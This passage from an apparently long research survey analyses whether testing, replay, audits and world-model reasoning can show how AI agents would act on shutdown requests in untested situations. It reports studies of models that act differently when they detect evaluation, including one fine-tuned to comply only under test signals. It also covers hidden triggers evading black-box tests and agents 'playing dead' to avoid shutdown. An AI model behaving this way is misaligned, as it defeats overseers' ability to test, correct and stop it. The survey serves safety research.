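They compared the two approaches on 250 short biographies, after shifting GPT2-XL's internal activations so that it would write about women instead of men. The person's most probable profession changed in 40% of cases when they reused the token noise, but in only 4% with their method. They also changed one word of the prompt for Reddit comments, using the same model. The dominant emotion changed in 32% of cases with the reused noise and 2% with their method. When another language model chose the categories instead of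 the researchers, the gap was smaller (54% and 27% for the comments).

These figures do not show that the second approach is more accurate. It conditions on the profession or emotion in the original text, so it is likely to preserve that detail, and the study has no independent record of what the model would have written. Pona and colleagues say that their method overrides the mechanism that generates the tokens. If the sampler reused its noise, a replay of the tokens shows what the software would have done, even if that looks inconsistent. Their method instead estimates what an agent with the same inclinations would have done. They prove that its answers average out to the model's probabilities, so tests of those probabilities cannot confirm or refute the method.

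### Does the sampler matter for safety?

A sceptic can object that a counterfactual which depends on the sampler's code has little to do with safety. Two agents with the same weights and the same response probabilities for every prompt may still differ in whether a reason would have prevented Tuesday's refusal. A developer could switch samplers without making the agent any safer or more dangerous. The choice of sampler looks like what De Lara calls arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

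The objection holds for future risk, which depends only on the agent's probabilities, and resampling estimates these directly. It is weaker for a past incident, because the sampler was part of the system that caused the incident. The choice of sampler is arbitrary only for an analyst who does not know which one was running. Someone who has the sampler's code and stored noise can check the answer by replaying the run.

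That answer may still mean little. If the agent would have complied under one sampler and refused under another, its weights made either response possible and the noise determined which one occurred. Blaming the operator's wording or the agent's training based on one replay would be misleading. An investigator can report whether the conclusion holds under other samplers. Suppose resampling Tuesday's exact situation shows that the agent refuses 30% of bare requests and 1% of requests with a reason. Then, whichever sampler it uses, at least 29 in 30 refusals of a bare request in that situation would have been compliance if the request had included a reason.

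Replay can also measure average effects, which does not depend on the meaning of any single counterfactual. Each replay with shared noise is still a fair sample of the agent's behaviour, so comparing many pairs gives the correct average effect under any sampler, usually with less random error than comparing unrelated runs. In the toy example with one die, a reason changes the outcome in 15% of runs. The difference between the paired outcomes has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. For two unrelated runs, it is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.34. Replay therefore needs fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision.

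### What an experiment can physically sample

Replay violates a standard assumption about experiments. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) assume that a unit can go through any given mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it, and may have a tolerance that remains even after an antidote. A copy of an agent started from a stored state is unaffected by earlier runs from that state.

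Where the assumption holds, some counterfactual data can still be collected. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from it, and they give an algorithm that decides whether a given distribution qualifies. The algorithm relies on counterfactual randomisation, in which an experimenter records what a unit would naturally have done and then changes the input to the next mechanism.

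For shutdown requests, a relay program could sit between the operator and the agent. It would record whether the operator's message contained a reason, then add or remove one at random before passing the message on. The developer could then measure how often the agent complies when the relay adds a reason the operator had not given (94% in the toy example). When there are only two kinds of request, the developer can already calculate this figure from logs and an ordinary experiment. The relay also works with three or more wordings, when the earlier algebra no longer does.

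Raghavan and Bareinboim give the example of an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors want to know whether it penalises certain colours of car. Giving drivers random cars would not isolate the system's response to colour, because a red car may also change how other people drive and so how fast the car goes. The auditors instead edit the colour in the video. The edited clip shows a red car moving exactly as the blue one did, so it combines the colour from one world with the motion from another. If the ticketing system can be re-run with the same randomness, the auditors can submit the same clip in both colours and find which drivers got a ticket only because of their car's colour.

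Without replay, no such technique can reveal both responses of the same unit. Maringgele and Etesami therefore treat the joint distribution of both responses as something an analyst can assume but no trial can measure, and they allow experiments that nobody can carry out to have infinite cost. If an agent's states and noise are stored, the experiment can be run and its cost is finite. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, likewise state the experimental capabilities that each counterfactual action needs, because a counterfactual with a clear mathematical definition may still be impossible to obtain in practice. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, study what else researchers can establish from counterfactual data. Earlier theory left this question out because researchers presumed that nobody could collect such data.

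### People and live services

Most agents work with people and services that nobody can copy. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent asked an engineer whether to finish the migration before stopping, and the engineer told it to continue. In a replay with a reason added, the agent may phrase its question differently or not ask at all. In either case the recorded reply no longer fits, and the engineer, if asked again, would already know what happened. Live services raise the same problem because a website's prices change, another company's server may fail at a different moment, and a sent email cannot be unsent. A replay is therefore reliable only up to the point where the altered run first sends something different to a person or service outside the snapshot.

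After that point, a simulator can stand in for the outside world, but its background factors may not match the real ones. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this mismatch can occur even when a world model (here, a simulator that learns from data) fits the recorded outcomes perfectly.

In the paper's example, the outcome has two coordinates, and the noise in them follows a bell curve that is the same in every direction. One simulator adds the same noise whatever the agent does, and another rotates the noise by an angle that depends on the action. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the noise, so both simulators fit the outcomes of every action perfectly. But if the noise pushed the original outcome east, the first simulator implies it would have done the same after a different action, while the second may imply a push north.

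Some agents cannot be copied, such as a competitor's agent that an analyst has seen only once. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) considers this case, whereas *Counterfactual World Models* concerns the environment. An analyst watches an unknown agent walk through an open gate on the right and pick up a red reward. A model built from many similar agents, each preferring one colour, predicts that this agent would still have picked up the red reward if the left gate had been open. The prediction depends on the agent belonging to that population. Without a suitable comparison group, the analyst has no basis for a counterfactual claim about the agent.

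## Situations that no test has covered

A developer who can replay runs as often as they like still has to choose which situations to put the agent in. Suppose two agents comply with every shutdown request in every situation tested. One would also comply during a database migration, but the other would finish the migration first. If no tester has sent a shutdown request during a migration, the two agents produce the same test record, however many runs it covers.

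The test record is equally probable under both agents, so it doesn't change the odds between them. If the developer thought before testing that the second agent was a thousand times less likely than the first, the record gives no reason to revise that estimate. Testing eliminates agents that refuse in the tested situations, but it cannot distinguish between those that remain.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example in which three agents must each cross a grid without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround the bridge. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. The third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky short cut when it sees few. All three pass every test, but half of the layouts in deployment have no guardrails, and in those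 only the first agent reliably avoids the lava.

An experiment can show how a system behaves in a situation that no test has covered, but it can't settle a same-run counterfactual. The difficulty is knowing which experiment to run and, sometimes, being able to run it.

### Why a situation goes untested

A situation may be rare in tests but common in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows on most days. More tests of the same kind will eventually include enough snow, but a great many may be needed.

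Tests may also include a situation without the testers noticing. Suppose an agent complies with 99% of shutdown requests early in a session and 60% late in a long one, and the testers do not record session length. If 5% of their tests come late, they measure 97% compliance. If half of the requests in deployment come late, the rate there is about 80%. Further tests would only make the 97% estimate more precise. Recording session length would have let the testers predict the lower rate in deployment.

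Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator must give the same verdict on any two inputs it does not distinguish. Adding a monitor helps only if it distinguishes some pair of inputs that the existing monitors treat as identical. A second reviewer who checks the same transcripts for the same warning signs therefore adds little.

Finally, some situations cannot be staged. A tester can show an agent what looks like the control panel of a live power grid, but cannot give it a real chance to black out a city. The test shows how the agent responds to an apparent opportunity, while the developer wants to know how it would respond to a real one. The two responses are the same if the agent cannot tell the difference. If it can, the test may overstate or understate how well the agent would behave. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a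 model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava calculates how badly a tester who sees only an agent's inputs and outputs can misjudge it. The agent behaves unsafely on some inputs, called triggers, and exactly like a safe agent on all others. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. L is the average loss on triggers minus the average loss on other inputs, so L = 1 if the agent always refuses to shut down on triggers and never refuses on other inputs.

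A passive tester draws m independent inputs from the test distribution. If none of them is a trigger, the record is exactly what a safe agent would have produced. The chance of this is (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger. If one in a million test inputs is a trigger and the tester runs 100,000 tests, the chance is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.90.

Suppose triggers make up one in a hundred deployment inputs, so the unsafe agent fails 1% of the time in deployment and the safe agent 0%. After a clean record, the tester has to report the same estimate for both agents. An estimate of 0.5%, for example, is wrong by half a percentage point for each. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least one point, so they average at least half a point. Since the record is clean 90% of the time, the expected error for at least one of the agents is 0.45 points or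 more.

Srivastava's theorem gives a general lower bound of (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on the expected error in the worse case. With these numbers the bound is 0.23 points, half the figure from the simple argument, so it is valid but somewhat loose.

The earlier 3/n rule does not protect against this. After 100,000 clean tests, it puts the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, which is correct for the test distribution, but the rate in deployment is more than 300 times that bound. The tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

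An adaptive tester chooses each input based on the agent's earlier answers and can go outside the test distribution. Srivastava analyses this case with triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that no choice of input is more likely than any other to find one. The worst-case expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). With one trigger per million inputs (ε = 10⁻⁶) and 100,000 queries (m = 10⁵), this lower bound is about one failure in 4.4 million requests.

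This bound is far weaker because it depends on ε and no longer on δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as anywhere else. An error rate of one in 4.4 million matters if each failure is catastrophic or if the agent handles billions of requests, but the bound does not show that a careful tester would miss a common problem. The proof also holds only if deployment is spread over many more inputs than the tester can try. If every user sent the same request, the tester could find out with a single query whether it was a trigger.

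The large error in the passive case comes from sampling the wrong distribution. To make triggers common in deployment but impossible for an adaptive tester to find, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks. This assumption models deliberate sabotage, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such an arrangement.

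### How much depends on which agents are possible

Srivastava says explicitly that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. The same reservation applies more strongly to Santos-Grueiro's theorem that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify whether an agent is aligned. It has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
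2. The possible agents include some that respond to signs of being tested.
3. At least two of the possible agents behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

The conclusion that no test of this kind can tell those two agents apart is little more than the third assumption restated. The proof does not use the second assumption. These tests cannot distinguish the agent that finishes its migration before stopping from the other agent, even though it takes no account of whether anyone is testing it.

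Tests leave an agent's behaviour in other situations uncertain if training could have produced another agent that behaves the same in the tests but differently elsewhere. If the range of possible agents is narrow enough, a few tests can cover situations nobody has tried. Suppose the developer somehow knew that the agent's only rule was to comply whenever the urgency of its work was below some fixed threshold. Compliance on the most urgent task would then guarantee compliance on every other task. But if the agent could respond to urgency, migrations and the day of the week in any combination, the same test would not show how it would behave on any other task.

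Large neural networks are close to the second case. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply fully when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation but to behave differently in contexts that had the same meaning without the signal. This shows that a language model can implement such a policy. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the result doesn't show how often a model would acquire such a policy by accident.

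The same argument applies to cars, since no crash test rules out brakes that fail only on one particular bridge. People still trust brakes because physics and engineering give them good reasons to think that bridges make no difference to brakes. Developers know much less about what can change a language model's behaviour, so they have to look at how often models that pass the same tests have behaved differently in other situations.

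### Models with equal scores that diverge

Ordinary training can produce models that score alike on a test but behave differently in other situations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes groups of models whose training differed only in details such as the random seed. Within a group, the models scored almost the same on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more under new conditions, such as corrupted photographs or, for models that detect eye disease, images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Underspecification means that the training data and the test score together do not determine which of many different models the developer gets.

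The digit classifiers of Khanzadeh and colleagues are a recent example of the same problem, since a classifier could score perfectly on familiar images by relying on either shape or colour.

The models in both studies diverged even though nobody had designed them to. Both studies concern recognition errors, however, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to treat a test differently from real use. A language model may behave differently because it is being tested.

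### Evaluation awareness

Ordinary tests cannot directly reveal whether an agent behaves differently when it is not being tested, because every run in the record is a test. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recognise tests (a capability called evaluation awareness) and whether recognising them changes what it does.

Li and colleagues tested how well language models can tell evaluations from real use. They asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well for one could work almost no better than chance for another.

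The result is given as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, models reached up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in the 2025 study scored below a simple human baseline.

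The figures need careful interpretation. All the judges tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as closer to real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for this, but earlier studies may have partly measured recognition of writing style. The judges also read finished transcripts and had a direct question to answer, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has seen only part of the interaction and may never consider the question.

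A low score on a test of whether a model can tell tests from real use would not be reassuring either, because a model that can tell them apart can answer as if it could not. Mahran proves that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but cannot show that it fails to draw one unless the model cooperates.

Developers sometimes look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's output for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite the system card of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. The absence of these remarks is only weak evidence that a model has not noticed a test, as Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They studied six models whose weights are public, and looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separated prompts mentioning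 a real user from prompts mentioning an evaluator. In every model, at the best layer, this direction also separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign that the model had noticed a test.

The internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model. The models may detect tests without mentioning them, or the direction may partly track the style of benchmark questions. Pushing the activations along this direction made the models mention tests more often, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

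There is less evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, but it suggests that it does in some cases. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a study in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and interventions that removed this reasoning could increase them. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness, which changed safety-relevant behaviour. These are interventions in Pearl's sense, so they are better evidence than a correlation between awareness and good conduct. But a model whose internals have been altered may behave differently from the way it normally does in deployment.

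The problem already affects real evaluations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model commented so often on being tested.

### If test and deployment inputs are exchangeable

The simplest assumption that would justify drawing conclusions about deployment from test results is that test and deployment inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same inputs is equally likely. Suppose a tester runs n tests and the agent then handles one real request. If the agent fails on exactly one of these n + 1 inputs, that input is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that the agent passes every test and then fails the real request is at most 1/(n + 1). This holds for any agent, however complicated, as long as it does not change between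 the tests and the request.

The evidence on evaluation awareness also counts against this assumption. If the transcripts that Li and colleagues collected were exchangeable, no judge could reliably score an AUROC above 0.5. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, at some cut-off, the judge flags evaluation transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than transcripts from real use. For an AUROC of 0.76, the gap is at least 31 points.

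Approximate exchangeability gives a weaker guarantee. Srivastava notes that if no set of inputs differs in probability by more than τ between the test distribution and deployment, the failure rates differ by at most τ. A clean test record is still informative if τ is 0.001, but if τ is 0.53, a system that never failed in tests could fail 53% of the time in deployment. The transcripts include the models' replies and cover different topics, so the inputs alone may be more alike than the 0.53 figure implies. But a developer who relies on the assumption has to show that τ is small, and these measurements suggest that it is not small for typical benchmarks.

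Differences between inputs matter only if the agent's behaviour depends on them. Santos-Grueiro therefore bounds how much behaviour can change between tests and real use by how much the agent's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. Suppose that tests and real use are equally common, and that the best possible guess from everything the agent observes is right with probability q. The frequency of any behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most 2q − 1. If the guess is right 50.5% of the time, the difference is at most one percentage point, and if it is right 75% of the time, the difference is at most fifty points.

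Santos-Grueiro's own version is looser. It limits the difference to √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the observations and the kind of situation. When the agent can tell with certainty which kind of situation it is in, I is 0.69 and the limit is 118%, which rules nothing out because the difference cannot exceed 100%. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the mutual information would have to be below 0.00005 nats.

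*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the limit from behaviour to harm by multiplying it by the largest possible loss. The proof works only if the same action does the same harm in a test as in deployment, which the paper does not require. For example, an agent that cannot tell a copy of a database from the real one might delete the copy in a test and the real one in deployment. Its behaviour would be identical, but deleting the real database would do more harm.

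### If similar situations produce similar behaviour

Exchangeability can fail even when every deployment input closely resembles a tested one. A developer might then assume that behaviour changes little between similar situations. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) works out what this assumption implies about shutdown. The paper models an agent that moves between states, some of which count as shut down, and the agent cannot leave those states.

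The first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal at a known goal. Two environments count as close if the same actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar states in both. Suppose that in the tested environment, every agent within a certain margin of the best possible score shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently close environment, every agent within half that margin shuts down within N + 1 steps.

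The result holds only if no other state closely resembles being shut down. Gunter and colleagues show how it fails otherwise by adding a state that is almost the same as shutdown, except that the agent has a small chance of leaving it at each step. Even if this changes the environment only very slightly, no nearly optimal agent ever really shuts down afterwards. They call this "playing dead". In software, a process that is suspended rather than ended could be such a state, so a developer would have to check that the deployment environment contains none.

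The second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and does not require a known goal. It assumes that the probabilities of the model's actions change at a limited rate as its internal representation of the input changes. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability that the agent eventually shuts down then falls by at most

size of the change × (number of shutdown states) × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)),

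where λ describes how slowly the agent settles. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.99. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 100 × 101, or 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown drops by no more than one percentage point, the change would have to be smaller than about one in a million. The measure of size also adds up changes over all states and actions, so in a realistic environment even a slight rewording could exceed that.

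Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful, and that an agent which eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as models improve, because a more capable model represents tests and real use more differently, even when they look alike to the developer. Developers with access to the model can at least measure this difference and see whether it is growing.

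Another reason for doubt is that a small change to a language model's input can change its output. In the replays by Chatzi and colleagues, changing one word in the opening of a story gave it a different ending. Every network may have a limit on how fast its behaviour changes as its input changes, but a high limit still allows opposite responses to two almost identical requests.

### If auditors sample from deployment itself

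Auditors can guarantee exchangeability by examining a random sample of what the agent did in deployment. In the example from Srivastava's passive case, triggers made up one in a million test inputs but one in a hundred deployment inputs. Auditors would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger, but only 299 random audits of deployment.

Random audits also deal with evaluation awareness. Auditors can choose which runs to examine after the agent has acted, so nothing in the agent's input can indicate which ones they will choose. The agent may behave better because it knows that audits exist, but it would do so in every run.

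Past runs are not enough to show how an agent would respond to rare events, such as shutdown requests, which few deployed agents receive often. An operator could instead issue real shutdown requests at randomly chosen moments of the agent's work, although this would interrupt some tasks. Because this experiment samples from the deployment distribution, it estimates how often the agent would comply at a typical moment. It needs more care than an audit of past runs, because the agent could recognise a request as a test if it looked different from a genuine one.

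Operators mostly need to stop an agent when something has gone wrong, and tests at typical moments may not cover those situations. If one moment in 10,000 is an emergency, 3,000 drills held at random moments have only a 26% chance of including one. If they include none, a clean record shows only that the agent stops reliably in routine situations, when stopping is easy.

Audits also describe a particular period. Next month's requests are exchangeable with last month's only if the users, the tools and the agent stay the same, and developers often change all three. An audit done before an agent had access to the company's bank account does not cover what the agent does once it has access. Auditors must also be able to recognise a failure. Given Mahran's result, this is a real constraint if the agent draws distinctions that the auditors do not.

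The most serious limit of random audits is that they can begin only after the agent is deployed. Suppose the agent causes a disaster once in a million requests and auditors examine a random 1% of runs. They need about three million audits for a 95% chance of catching a case. By then the agent has handled 300 million requests and caused about 300 disasters, which people would notice without an audit. Reviewing actions before they take effect would prevent the harm in the audited 1%, but not in the rest. Random audits therefore come too late for harm that is both rare and irreversible. Tests may never include the situation that causes such harm, and a staged version is informative only if the agent responds to it as it would to the real one.

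## Predicting an agent from its model of the world

When developers cannot stage a situation, they can still try to predict what an agent would do in it from what the agent wants and believes. People predict each other this way: if a colleague wants to catch the nine o'clock train and believes the station is ten minutes away, we can guess when she will leave, even on a day unlike any we have seen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much this method can predict when the only evidence about an agent's beliefs is its past behaviour. They derive bounds much like the earlier ones from logs, except that the unknown quantities are the agent's beliefs.

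### Grounded agents

An agent's world model is a structural causal model of its environment. The agent behaves as if this model were true, but it need not contain the model's equations. It observes a context C and chooses the decision D that has the highest expected utility under its world model. The utility, Y, lies between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version the evaluator can observe it.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the correct distribution of outcomes for each of its decisions there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the observed variables and the hat marks the agent's model. Grounding is a plausible assumption for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The evaluator needs the same distributions, so the records must cover every decision, including those a perfect maximiser would never take.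 Bellot and colleagues suggest the agent may have explored for a while before it settled on its preferred decisions.

Grounding concerns only the effects of the agent's own decisions, so it does not determine what the agent believes would happen if something else in the environment changed.

### A medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. The patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the system nor the evaluator can observe. The system is grounded, so it knows how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

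The next table shows two world models, M and N, that agree on everything observed so far. The last two columns show what each model implies once everyone's blood pressure is 1.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 / 1 | M, pressure set to 1: treatment 0 / 1 | N, pressure set to 1: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
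| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

With the usual patients, a system that maximises recovery chooses treatment 1 under either model. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, a system with model M still chooses treatment 1 (0.8 against 0.2), but a system with model N switches to treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.4).

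The patients whose blood pressure was already 1 are not enough to predict which treatment the system will choose. Treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 only half, which suggests that the system will choose treatment 1. But these patients are types 1 and 4. The drug also changes the blood pressure of types 2, 3 and 5, who may respond differently. Even a doctor who knew that M was the true model could not be sure what the system would choose, because the system may have learned N.

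### The preference gap

The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's own world model. For decisions d and d\* in context c, after a change σ to the environment,

Δ(d over d\*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d\*), c].

If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d to d\*. An evaluator who does not know the agent's world model can calculate the lowest value of Δ over all models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d\*, whichever of those models it has.

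In the medical example, types 1 and 4 had a blood pressure of 1 all along, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 cures both types, and treatment 0 cures only type 4. The other 60% of patients could respond in any way. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures none of them and treatment 0 cures them all. The recovery rates are then 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0, so the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.4. Model N reaches this bound. In the worst case for treatment 0, it cures none of the 60% and treatment 1 cures them all. The rates are then 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for treatment 1, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.8.

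Both lower bounds are negative, so the evaluator cannot rule out either treatment. The data narrow the range a little, since without data each gap could be as low as −1.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a given context and changed environment if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision. It is strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out all decisions but one. With only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the evaluator can rule out the dangerous decisions.

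### When a decision can be ruled out

The main theorem generalises this calculation to any intervention that sets some variables Z to fixed values z. For runs with decision d, let p_d be the share in which Z already had the value z, r_d the share in which the context was also c, and m_d the average outcome when both were true. The lowest and highest expected utilities that a grounded agent could assign to the decision are then:

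lowest(d) = m_d r_d / (r_d + 1 − p_d)

highest(d) = (m_d r_d + 1 − p_d) / (r_d + 1 − p_d)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if lowest(d) is greater than highest(d\*) for some pair of decisions d and d\*. The evaluator knows the outcome only for runs where Z already had the value z. All other runs, a share 1 − p_d, might end up in context c after the intervention, where they might all fail with d and succeed with d\*. The inequality means that d is still better in that case. If no pair of decisions satisfies it, Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data but lead to different choices.

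The condition holds in this shutdown example, which uses invented numbers. An agent is asked to stop and can either stop or carry on. In 90% of its training runs, the request came through an authenticated channel, and in those runs stopping earned a reward 80% of the time and carrying on 50% of the time. The company now authenticates every request. With no other context to consider, the expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for stopping and at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 for carrying on. The gap is at least 0.17, so a grounded agent that maximises expected reward will stop.

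The prediction is possible only if the new condition was common enough in training. If stopping has an advantage of g in the runs where the condition held, the condition must have held in more than 1/(1 + g) of all runs. That threshold is 77% for an advantage of 30 percentage points, and 50% for the largest possible advantage. Only 40% of the medical system's patients had a blood pressure of 1, so no set of outcomes could have made the system predictable.

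This greatly limits how much the theorem helps with untested situations. It covers deployments where a condition that usually held in training always holds. If a database migration was under way in 1% of training runs, the lower bound for a deployment where one is always under way is −0.98 at best. The bound approaches −1 as that share approaches zero, so for a condition that never occurred in training, the evaluator learns nothing about what the agent prefers.

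The lower bound is also weaker for rare contexts. Suppose the agent can see what kind of work it is doing, database work makes up a tenth of runs, and the rates are the same as before. For database work, the lower bound on the gap falls from 0.17 to −0.38, because the theorem allows for authentication of a request changing the kind of work the agent sees. An evaluator who knows this is impossible can apply the simple calculation to the database runs alone and get 0.17 again.

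### Several environments and vague changes

An agent that has learned in several environments is easier to predict. Suppose that in the new deployment, every request will be authenticated and every task urgent. In training, 80% of requests were authenticated and half of all tasks were urgent, independently of each other, so both conditions held in only 40% of runs. That is too few to rule out any decision. If the agent is also grounded in an environment where every task was urgent, both conditions held in 80% of the runs there, and an advantage of more than 25 points for stopping is enough to rule out the other decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment in which developers have already set some of the relevant variables never gives looser bounds than the original one. The evaluator can also combine the lower limit for one decision from one environment with the upper limit for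 the other decision from a different environment.

Suppose the agent no longer knows exactly what has changed, only that blood pressure works differently in the new population. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the data. In the medical example, type 3 patients recover with treatment 0 and not with treatment 1. The agent might believe that type 3 patients keep their blood pressure while everybody else's switches to the other value, and that treatment 0 would cure those other patients at that value but treatment 1 would not. Nobody has seen them at that value, so no data contradict this. Treatment 0 would then cure everybody and treatment 1 nobody. If the agent instead believes that types 1 and 2 keep their blood pressure, it can reach the opposite conclusion.

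Some information about the new environment restores some predictability. If the system also learns that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, the theorem for this case gives lower bounds for those patients of −0.56 on the gap in favour of treatment 1 and −1 on the gap in favour of treatment 0. The theorem does not always give the tightest bounds, and counting the patient types directly raises the second bound to −0.89. Neither set of bounds rules out either treatment.

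### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

An evaluator may also want to know whether an agent's decisions are unfair or harmful according to its own model of the world. Bellot and colleagues adapt Kusner and colleagues' definition, under which a decision is fair to people in one group if they would have fared equally well in another. The counterfactual fairness gap is the agent's expected utility for members of group 0 had they belonged to group 1, minus its expected utility for them as they are.

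Suppose an agent approves loans, and 70% of the men it approves repay. Grounding fixes the second term at 0.7. The first term is the share of these men the agent believes would have repaid had they been women. The data do not restrict this term, so the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the repayment rate, the range is 1 wide and includes zero, so behaviour can never show that an agent regards its decisions as unfair, or as nearly fair.

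The earlier, similar question about shutdown requests had an exact answer only because an experiment had set the request from outside. An exact answer for the fairness gap would need an environment that assigned sex or ethnicity at random. Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, where the protected attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. This is an interventional quantity. Behaviour narrows its range, but that range also always includes zero.

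Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. On the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms a person if the default decision would have left them better off. With outcomes of 0 and 1, the expected harm is the probability that the default would have succeeded and the chosen decision fails. The agent is grounded for both decisions, so the evaluator knows both success rates. Counting as for the probabilities of causation gives

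max(0, E_default[Y] − E_d[Y]) ≤ harm ≤ min(E_default[Y], 1 − E_d[Y]).

For the usual patients, treatment 1 cures 60% and treatment 0 cures 40%. If treatment 1 is the default, the system must believe that choosing treatment 0 harms between 20% and 60% of them. The range for harm is never more than half as wide as the range for fairness. The formula printed in the paper does not match the paper's definition. It gives the range for the probability that both decisions succeed, so it would assign the maximum harm to a choice between two treatments that always work.

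### Imperfect knowledge and proxy goals

Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded. Bellot and colleagues let the system's beliefs differ from the true distribution by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which means the probability it assigns to any event is off by at most 0.1. They searched for the worst case by random sampling and found lower bounds of −0.55 and −0.88 in the medical example, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 under perfect grounding. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. In the shutdown example, the same error lowers the bound from 0.17 to −0.03, so the evaluator can no longer predict that the agent will stop.

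The agent may also fail to notice small differences in expected utility. If it reliably prefers a decision only when the gap is larger than a threshold λ, the lower bound on the gap has to exceed λ instead of zero. The shutdown prediction holds for a threshold of 0.1 but not for 0.2.

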